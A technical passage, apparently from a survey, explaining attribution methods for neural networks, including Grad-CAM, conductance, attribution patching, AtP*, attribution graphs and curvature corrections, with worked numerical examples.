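*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies this kind of change to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps based on the logits then consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. Because the change to the network was deliberate, the result shows what is possible, but not how large the shared shift is in ordinary networks.

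Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful because the logits partly encode how typical an image is of its class, which is separate from what distinguishes the class from others. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with a penalty that encourages such encoding. The gradients of these networks were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could lose without becoming less accurate. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The better gradients fit their explanation, but the penalty also makes the network smoother, which could by itself produce cleaner gradients.

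They advise against using logit gradients, but probabilities have their own problems, including the saturation seen in the fireboat photograph. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits. Subtracting one logit from another removes the shared shift without the softmax's flattening, but the difference explains only why the model prefers one class to the other. Tiny ripples in the difference can also still distort its gradient. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to any score changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10.

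### Correlated features and retrained models

Attributions can also be correct for one network and wrong for another that performs equally well. If two features are almost identical in the data, a model that uses only x₁ and a model that uses only x₂ make nearly the same predictions, but their attributions rank the features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining, and place every correlated feature above or below the others. The proof assumes that nearly equally good models with opposite rankings exist, and the conclusion follows almost immediately.

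The work is a preprint by three independent researchers and has not been peer-reviewed. They checked the proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not that the assumption holds for a particular dataset. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which produces ties between interchangeable features. Their account of earlier work needs care because they describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients satisfies both.

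*Signal or noise?* provides separate evidence of instability in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Accurate networks can compute different functions, so each map may still describe its own network correctly. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat one network's map as a finding about the heart.

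## Attribution to hidden units

Two networks can give the same outputs and still compute them differently. To study the computation inside a particular network, researchers attribute its output to hidden units, such as neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features.

The simplest approach ranks units by the size of their activations. An activation measures how strongly a unit responded to the input, but the unit's effect on the output depends on what later layers do with that activation. Suppose a logit is 0·a₁ + 4·a₂ − 2·a₃ and the three activations are 10, 0.5 and 3. The most active unit contributes nothing, the least active one contributes 2, and the third contributes −6. A unit with large outgoing weights may also have no effect, because a later layer can cancel its contribution. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat ranking by activation only as a first screening step.

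A ReLU's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested ranking units by activation on an image classifier. The units were filters, groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the largest activations and switched them off one at a time. The correlation between a filter's activation and the resulting drop in the logit was 0.07.

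### Direct output contribution

In a transformer, every attention head and neuron adds a vector to a running sum called the residual stream. The last step of the network multiplies this sum by an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. Each logit therefore splits into one piece per component. For a neuron with activation a that writes the vector v, the direct contribution to the logit of token t is

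a · (v · uₜ) / s,

where uₜ is the token's output vector and s is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the sum. To explain the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, replace uₜ with the difference between their output vectors. If a is 3, the product of v with that difference is 0.8 and s is 2, then the neuron contributes 1.2 to the preference for "Paris". The formula treats s as a constant, although removing the neuron would change it slightly.

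The same multiplication, without the activation, shows which words a neuron promotes. Zhang and colleagues mention neurons that promote related words together, such as "press", "news" and "media". They also describe attention heads in GPT-2 involved in completing a sentence with the right name, some of which write a vector that raises the correct name while others write one that lowers it. Such readings are less reliable in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in the same coordinates as the output.

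Direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers compute from the unit's vector. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The units that respond to "Analytics" raise the logit of "DAG" mainly by activating later units that promote the letter A, so their direct contribution understates their effect.

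Many units make no direct contribution to the next-word logit. Only attention moves information between token positions, so a neuron at an earlier position can affect that logit only through a later attention head. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) measured the ratio of the direct effect of patching a unit to its total effect. The median ratio was 0 across all units and 0.77 among units with any direct effect.

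### Grad-CAM

Gradients include the indirect routes, because the backward pass follows every path from a unit to the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use them to turn the last convolutional layer of an image classifier into a heatmap. Each filter in that layer produces an activation map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The method has five steps:

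1. Run the image through the network and save the activation maps A¹, …, Aᴷ. In the classifier VGG-16, each map is a 14 × 14 grid.
2. Run a backward pass from the logit of the chosen class to get the slope for every cell of every map.
3. Average the slopes over each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Set negative cells to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

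In symbols, with Z cells per map,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Some classifiers average each map over all positions and then compute the logit as a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, every cell of a map has the same slope, so step 3 loses no information. The cells of the heatmap before step 5 add up to the logit, apart from any constant term. An earlier method, class activation mapping, works only for these networks.

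In other networks, the averaging can remove a map that matters. Suppose a map has two cells with activations 4 and 0 and slopes 2 and −2. The average slope is 0, so the map disappears from the heatmap, although gradient times activation would give the first cell a score of 8. Step 5 also removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because the heatmaps located objects less well without it.

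On ImageNet, bounding boxes drawn from Grad-CAM heatmaps had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes from gradient maps of the same network. The heatmaps also differ between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for each class covers the matching animal, while guided backpropagation gives nearly identical images for both classes.

A 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears made the network classify the image as "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen the heatmap by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation picture. But if guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image, as Nie and Zhang argue, the added detail is weak evidence of what drove the decision.

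### Conductance

Grad-CAM uses slopes at a single input, so it can miss a filter whose effect has saturated. Dhamdhere and colleagues address this with conductance, which measures how much of the integrated gradients attribution passes through a unit. For a hidden unit y,

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where the slopes are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′), on the straight line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ in the integrated gradients formula is a sum with one term for each unit in the layer. Conductance keeps the term for y.

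If every route from input to output passes through a layer, the conductances of its units add up to F(x) − F(x′). Every such layer has the same total, so adding conductances from different layers counts it more than once.

Gradient times activation and conductance give the hidden unit y different scores in a network that computes y = 2x and then outputs min(y, 1), with input 1 and baseline 0. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print a maximum instead of a minimum, but their example works only with a minimum.) At the input, y is 2 and small changes in y don't change the output, so gradient times activation is 0. Along the path from the baseline, the output equals y until y reaches 1, so the conductance of y is 1, the full rise in the output.

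The formula can be made cheaper to compute. As the input moves along the path, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂y/∂xᵢ is simply the rate at which y changes, so

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

Software can record y at each step, multiply each change in y by the slope of the score at that point, and add up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence. This method avoids computing the slopes ∂y/∂xᵢ, which helps with scaling. Dhamdhere and colleagues had limited a test to 100 images because their own implementation scaled poorly.

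The second formula also shows that conductance follows a curve through the hidden layer, even though the input moves in a straight line. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1, the hidden units are y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the score is y₁·y₂. The conductances are ⅓ and ⅔. Applying integrated gradients directly to the hidden layer, along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives ½ and ½. The network produces every point on the curve for some interpolated input, whereas the straight line can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. An advantage of the straight line is that its result depends only on the endpoints and the later layers, not on how the earlier layers shape the curve between those endpoints.

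In the test that switched off filters, the correlation with the drop in the logit was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation, each calculated on the ten filters that the method ranked highest. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the test biased towards gradient times activation, because both concern removing one filter at a time. That is a good reason to prefer gradient times activation for predicting the effect of removing one filter.

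Conductance did better in a second test, in which small classifiers learned to tell five kinds of image apart using only a few filters. With five filters chosen by conductance, average accuracy over four tasks was 69%, compared with 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation alone. With 20 filters, the figures were 88%, 84% and 60%. The filters chosen by conductance therefore carry information about a class, but the original network may not use that information as the classifiers do.

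### Attribution patching

For language models, a black image or an all-zero input is often less useful as a baseline than a second prompt. Activation patching measures what happens when one unit takes its value from that second prompt, but it requires a separate run for every unit. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once with gradients. For the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the algorithm is:

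1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save every unit's activation, ã.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and save every unit's activation, a, along with the target score, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
3. Run one backward pass from the target score in step 2 to get the slope ∂F/∂a for every unit.
4. For each unit, compute (ã − a)·∂F/∂a. If the unit is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, multiply component by component and add up the products.

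If a neuron's activation is 0.2 in the Colosseum run and 1.7 in the Eiffel Tower run, and its slope is 0.6, the estimated effect of patching the Eiffel Tower value into the Colosseum run is (1.7 − 0.2) · 0.6 = 0.9. Kramár and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, from the prompt without the behaviour into the prompt with it, so their slopes come from the run with the behaviour. The two directions can give different scores, as they can in activation patching.

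Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over many pairs of prompts. A unit with effects of 2 on one pair and −2 on another then gets a score of 2, whereas averaging the signed estimates would give it 0 and hide its effects. However, the absolute values no longer show which way the unit pushes the output.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are, while activation patching needs a forward pass for each unit. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They count each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Testing them all with activation patching on a single pair of prompts would take 2.7 billion forward passes, or about a month even at a thousand passes per second.

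Kramár and colleagues check units with activation patching in order of estimated effect, starting with the largest. This catches overestimated effects, but it can miss an important unit whose estimate is close to zero.

Gradient times activation is the special case in which the replacement value is zero. Setting ã = 0 in the formula gives

(0 − a)·∂F/∂a = −a·∂F/∂a.

The minus sign appears because the formula estimates the change caused by removing the unit, while gradient times activation estimates the unit's contribution. In the example above, replacing the neuron's activation of 0.2 with zero has an estimated effect of −0.12, while replacing it with 1.7 has an estimated effect of 0.9. A neuron that is nearly inactive on the first prompt gets a small score from gradient times activation, even if the second prompt activates it strongly and changes the answer.

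### Edges between units

A score for a unit doesn't show which later units its effect passes through. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) instead score the connections between components, using a method they call edge attribution patching. An edge from component u to component v represents the part of v's input that comes from u. Patching the edge changes what v receives from u, while every other component still receives u's original output.

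The score of the edge is the change in u's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the slope of the target score with respect to v's input:

(ãᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂F/∂zᵥ,

where zᵥ is the input to v. One backward pass is enough for all the edges because zᵥ is a sum. Increasing any term of a sum by a small amount has the same effect on the total, so all the edges into v share the same slope.

Suppose u's output changes by (1, −2). If the slope at v's input is (0.5, −0.25), the edge from u to v scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the slope at another component w is (−0.5, 0.25), the edge from u to w scores −1. A component's own attribution patching score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If v and w are the only components that receive u's output, u's own score is 0, even though u affects the target score through both.

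An attention head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what information it copies. Scoring the edges from u to each input separately lets a researcher tell whether u changes where the head attends or what it copies.

Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute size of their scores, averaged over pairs of prompts, and keep the top k as a circuit, a small part of the network that may be responsible for the task. The sign of a score still helps to interpret the edge. In a name-completion task, edges from heads that promote the correct name mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them reduces the model's preference for that name, while edges from heads that oppose the correct name mostly had positive scores.

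The method fails completely for some target scores. One example is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far a patch moves the model's probabilities from the original ones. It is 0 before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of 0. The difference between two logits does not have this problem.

### Gradients averaged along the patch

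The gradient at a single point can give a poor estimate of how a large change in a hidden unit affects the output, as it can for an input feature. Averaging the gradient along the change is the obvious fix, but the result depends on which other units change at the same time.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give a version of integrated gradients that moves one internal quantity from its baseline to its actual value and holds the others at their current values, except those that depend on it. By completeness, the result for a unit with a single activation is exactly its patching effect. One additional forward pass would measure that effect directly, so there is no reason to compute it this way. The calculation is more useful when the quantity is a vector, such as the activations of a whole layer, because it divides the effect of patching the vector among its components.

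EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, moves everything at once. Its path runs between the embeddings of the two prompts:

1. Mix the embeddings of the two prompts in n different proportions.
2. For each mixture, run the model and a backward pass, and save the slope at every component's input.
3. Average the n slopes for each component.
4. Multiply each average by the change in the sending component's output between the two original prompts.

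This takes n backward passes for all the edges together. But the average slope now describes the effect of changing the whole input, while a patch changes only one part of the network.

The difference shows up in a score with two hidden units, F = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5). Both activations are 1 on the prompt that receives the patch and 0 on the other prompt, and they change at a constant rate along the path. The effect of patching a₁ from 1 to 0 comes out as follows:

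| Method | Slope in a₁ | Effect of patching a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | not used | −0.5 |
| Attribution patching | 1, before the patch | −1 |
| Average while only a₁ moves | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average while both units move, as in EAP-IG | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Attribution patching overstates the effect, because the score stops falling halfway through the patch. Moving both units together understates it, because the score reaches zero a quarter of the way along the path. The two attributions of −0.25 still add up to −0.5, the effect of patching both units.

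EAP-IG scores may not even add up to the total change in the output, because EAP-IG multiplies a unit's average slope by its total change, whereas conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change at that step. For the score y₁·y₂ with y₁ = x and y₂ = x², as x goes from 0 to 1, EAP-IG gives ⅓ and ½, which add up to ⅚ instead of 1. EAP-IG scores are therefore better suited to ranking units or edges than to dividing the output among them.

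### Sparse autoencoder features

Attribution patching also applies to sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder writes the activation vector x of a layer as

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ + b + e,

where aⱼ is the activation of feature j, fⱼ is the feature's direction, b is a constant vector and e is the remainder that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If g is the slope of the target score with respect to x, then the slope with respect to aⱼ is the product fⱼ·g. One backward pass through the language model gives g, and the score of each feature is

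(ãⱼ − aⱼ) · (fⱼ·g).

The remainder gets the score (ẽ − e)·g. The scores of the features and the remainder add up exactly to the first-order estimate for patching the whole layer. Suppose two features change by 3 and −1, their slopes are 0.4 and 0.5, and the remainder scores 0.6. The features then score 1.2 and −0.5, so the total is 1.3. Nearly half of it comes from the remainder, which has no interpretation.

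The scores also depend on how finely the autoencoder divides up concepts. Zhang and colleagues note that dictionaries typically contain 16 to 128 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. A large dictionary may split one concept among many narrow features, each with a small score. Ameisen and colleagues saw such splitting in features from a related method, where no single feature was active on all twelve prompts they found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that have their own specific features. For example, a feature for American cities may not respond to New York or Los Angeles. A researcher who ranks features one at a time can then overlook a concept whose features matter as a group.

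### Attribution graphs

Tracing a feature's effect on another feature is harder than tracing its effect on the output, because the route passes through nonlinear parts of the network. Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute model in which the direct effect of one feature on another is exactly linear, so they avoid approximating the nonlinear parts with a gradient. They draw the effects as an attribution graph.

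The substitute replaces the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons between its attention layers. In their place is a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of the MLPs from a small number of active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, the method works as follows:

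1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, the scales used in normalisation, the MLP outputs and the active transcoder features.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At every layer, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version as a constant, called an error node.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their saved values.
4. For each feature or logit t, run a backward pass to find the linear weight w from every earlier feature, input token and error node s.
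5. Multiply each weight by the activation of its source to get the edge Aₛₜ = aₛ·wₛₜ.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

An attention head multiplies its attention pattern by the information it carries, and both depend on the input. Freezing the pattern makes the calculation linear, because only a weighted sum remains. Freezing likewise reduces normalisation to division by a constant. The edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold is applied.

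In the "DAG" example, the graph has three main paths, one for each word. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the features for one word at a time in the original model. The features for the corresponding letter became weaker, as expected from the graph.

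Ameisen and colleagues choose what to keep in step 6 by adding up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The resulting influence score can rank nodes, but it has no sign and isn't a contribution to the logit. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

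Most of the computation goes into training the transcoder, before any graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2, a family of open language models, takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each graph then needs a backward pass for every feature it traces, while attribution patching needs only one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes these graphs for popular open-weight models, and said that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

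### What the substitute model and the freezing hide

The exact linearity is a property of the substitute model, which may compute its answer differently from the original. Without error nodes or freezing, a substitute built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded cases where the original predicted the next word wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, but this would happen even with an untrained transcoder, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

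Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Changing a feature in both the substitute and the original model and comparing the effects is a better test than comparing the models' unmodified outputs. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. These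 results support using graphs to choose which features to test, but not to predict the exact size of an effect many layers away.

These experiments also froze the original model's attention patterns. The direct effect of one feature on the next is then almost certain to agree with the graph, because both follow the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether later steps in a chain respond as predicted.

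Even within the substitute, removing a feature can have a nonlinear effect, although the edges are linear. Suppose a feature activates only if its input exceeds 1, and two edges supply 0.8 and 0.7, giving an activation of 1.5. Removing the second edge leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 1.5 to 0 even though the edge supplied only 0.7.

Freezing attention means the graph omits any effect a feature has by changing attention. Suppose a head's output is its attention to a word, 0.9, multiplied by the information it copies from that word, 2. If removing a feature would lower the attention to 0.1 and leave the information unchanged, the output would fall from 1.8 to 0.2. The graph gives that feature an edge of zero, because it treats the 0.9 as a constant.

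For some prompts, this missing part is most of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but does not show why attention selected that word, probably because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

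Inactive features are missing as well. An edge is the source's activation times its weight, so a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges, even though its inactivity may explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To find such features, they compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and looked at the features active on at least one of the two. Attribution patching makes this kind of comparison automatically. A feature that is active on only one of the two prompts has a nonzero difference ã − a, so it gets a score whenever its slope is nonzero.

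## Errors of attribution patching and their correction

Attribution patching assumes that the target score keeps changing at its initial rate over the whole patch. When that rate changes, the estimate can be far too small, be far too large or have the wrong sign.

### One attention weight

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two words. It computes a score for each word, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The weight of the first word is the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the first score minus the second. If a patch moves z from 6 to 0, this weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498.

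The slope at z = 6 is only 0.00247, so the first-order estimate is −6 · 0.00247 = −0.015, about 3% of the true change. The second derivative there is −0.00245, so adding the curvature term, ½ · 36 · (−0.00245) = −0.044, only brings the estimate to −0.059. Both terms use derivatives at z = 6, where the function is nearly flat, but most of the change happens near z = 0.

Gradients taken along the patch capture the change. With the patch split into five equal steps, the slopes at the midpoints z = 5.4, 4.2, 3, 1.8 and 0.6 are 0.004, 0.015, 0.045, 0.122 and 0.229. Their average is 0.083, so the estimated change is −6 · 0.083 = −0.498.

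Patching in the opposite direction overestimates the effect. At z = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the first-order estimate for moving z from 0 to 6 is 1.5, although the weight can rise by no more than 0.5. This estimate is three times too large, whereas the estimate for moving z from 6 to 0 is 34 times too small.

### Where the errors come from

Saturated attention, as in this example, often causes attribution patching to miss important units. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They found that many of the important units that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

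Cancellation can also cause large relative errors. A unit can raise the score directly and lower it through later layers, so a small error in either effect can be large compared with their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

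Errors also come from curvature in later layers, which affects units that don't feed directly into a softmax. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the target score with respect to the neuron's input. In the three model families they tested, the target score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they used the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

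Researchers can reduce one source of error without extra computation by scoring a neuron's output instead of its input. Patching either one has the same true effect, because the input determines the output, but the gradient with respect to the output doesn't have to approximate the activation function. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neuron inputs and 4% for neuron outputs. Kramár and colleagues use neuron outputs for this reason.

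Attribution patching is less accurate for large units than for small ones. On the same model, the median error was 4% for attention heads but 45% for the residual stream. A patch to the residual stream is usually a much larger change, so the slope at the starting point predicts its effect less well.

### Measured agreement

Syed and colleagues compared the two methods edge by edge on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). For the edges whose effects were most overestimated, the score changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off.

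Syed and colleagues conclude from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but the slope doesn't show this for edges in general. In a least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation between the estimates and the measured effects times the ratio of their standard deviations. Here the correlation is √0.27 = 0.52, so the standard deviations are almost equal. Most of the gap between 0.531 and 1 therefore comes from scatter, with some edges overestimated and others underestimated.

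The estimates were still useful for finding circuits, since a method can separate important edges from unimportant ones even when its individual scores are inaccurate. On two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search based on activation patching at recovering circuits that people had already worked out. Running that search on the edges that remained after attribution patching improved the result on the docstring task.

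Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. Attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in GR00T N1.7, but not in π0.5. Their target score, a squared error, adds curvature, but they used it for both models, so it can't fully explain the difference. Researchers therefore need to recheck some estimates when they move to a new model.

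### The AtP* corrections

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, changes how attribution patching handles queries and keys. To score a query, it does the following:

1. Combine the query from the replacement prompt with the keys from the original prompt, and recompute the softmax.
2. Subtract the original attention weights from the new ones.
3. Multiply the differences by the slopes of the target score with respect to the attention weights, and add up the products.

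For a key, the method recomputes the attention weights of every query that can attend to it. In the sigmoid example, the recomputed change in the weight is exact and rounds to −0.498. If the target score has a slope of 2 with respect to that weight, the new estimate is −0.995, compared with −0.030 for ordinary attribution patching. The slope is still a first-order estimate, so the method does not correct errors caused by curvature after the attention step. Recomputing the weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

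GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the unit with a direct effect of 1 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99 is in a 24-layer network, and its indirect route passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other 22 gives 0.01. The sum is 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives 0.053. The score has risen from 0.01 to about half the true effect of 0.1, so the unit is less likely to be overlooked.

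The GradDrop score is useful for ranking units, but it doesn't estimate the patching effect. If a unit's direct and indirect effects cancelled exactly, its true effect would be 0, but its GradDrop score would still be positive.

Kramár and colleagues highlight three low-ranked neurons that GradDrop moved up the ranking. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low rank. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts. Most of the improvement for attention units came from recomputing the softmax.

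AtP* still checks the highest estimates exactly. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the most important units. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching units in blocks, and AtP* did better still. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where a patch changes much more than one fact.

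### A bound on the units that were missed

An important unit can still rank too low to be measured exactly. Kramár and colleagues limit this risk by patching random groups of units:

1. Include each unit in a group with a fixed probability, patch the whole group and record the effect. Repeat many times.
2. For each unit, average the effects of the groups that contain it and of the groups that don't. The difference estimates the unit's own effect.
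3. Use the variation between groups to calculate the largest effect the unit could plausibly have.
4. Take the highest of these limits over all units that weren't measured exactly.

Suppose the groups with a certain neuron lower the score by 1.2 on average and those without it by 1.1, with a standard error of 0.05 on the difference. The neuron's estimated effect is 0.1 in size, and the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 0.1 + 2.33 · 0.05 = 0.22. If no other unmeasured unit has a higher limit, AtP* has probably missed no effect larger than 0.22.

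The estimate is unbiased only if the effect of patching a group is the sum of its members' effects. Kramár and colleagues show that a simple kind of interaction introduces a small bias, which grows with the probability of including each unit. Strong interactions could make the bound too low. The test needs the least compute when it estimates an average over many prompt pairs, because each random group can use a different pair. In that setting, it took much less compute than measuring 1,024 units on every pair.

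### RelP and GIM

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the change in activation from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. At an activation function, for example, it uses the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, instead of the slope.

The GELU activation function, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, shows what this changes. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Near z = −0.75 it reaches its minimum, so its slope is almost zero, but the ratio f(z)/z is 0.227. The table compares the two estimates of the change in GELU's output when a patch replaces −0.75 with another value:

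| Replacement value | True change | Estimate from the slope | Estimate from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 1.011 | 0.001 | 0.397 |
| −1.5 | 0.070 | −0.001 | −0.170 |

The ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so at a single activation function it gives the exact effect of replacing z with zero. For other replacement values, it can be more or less accurate than the local slope. In the last row, it has the wrong sign and a larger error. Researchers should check RelP against activation patching for the replacement values they use.

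GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax. For token i with attention weight pᵢ, the slope of the target score with respect to that token's attention score is

pᵢ · (vᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ),

where vⱼ is the slope with respect to the weight of token j. The subtracted sum is there because the weights must add up to 1, so when one token loses attention, the others gain it.

This redistribution can hide an important token. Suppose two words carry the same information and each have an attention score of 5, while a third word has a score of 0 and carries nothing useful. The first two words have a combined weight of 0.997. If a patch lowers one of their scores from 5 to 0, most of that word's attention moves to the other, and the combined weight is still 0.993. If both scores fall to 0, the combined weight drops to 0.667. Zhang and Wang call this effect self-repair, and say that GIM removes the gradient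 term that causes it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) write in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that GIM also changes how the gradient passes through normalisation.

Activation patching also lets the softmax redistribute attention, so removing this redistribution from the gradient can make it a less accurate estimate of the measured effect of a single patch. Zhang and Wang's results fit this explanation. For the five most important attention heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But in a separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. They point out that GIM was designed to find sets of edges that reproduce a model's behaviour. A method can do this well even if its estimate of the effect of patching one head is inaccurate.

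### Adding the curvature of the whole network

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching with the curvature of the whole network after the patched unit. If δ is the change in the unit's activation and H is the Hessian of the target score with respect to that activation, the corrected estimate is

δ·∂F/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ.

The whole Hessian would require too much computation, but the formula uses only its product with δ. Software first computes the gradient in a form that can be differentiated again. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and runs a second backward pass to get Hδ.

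The size of the correction relative to the original estimate is called the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ·∂F/∂a|.

A score near 0 means the curvature term is negligible, and a score near 1 means it is about as large as the estimate. For long patches, the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the corrected formula at the start of each. If the Hessian changes at a limited rate along the patch, the error bound falls in proportion to 1/K².

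In the table, the sigmoid again stands in for the network:

| Change in z | True change | First-order estimate | Reliability score | One correction | Five corrected steps | Five midpoint gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | 3.0 | −0.059 | −0.488 | −0.498 |
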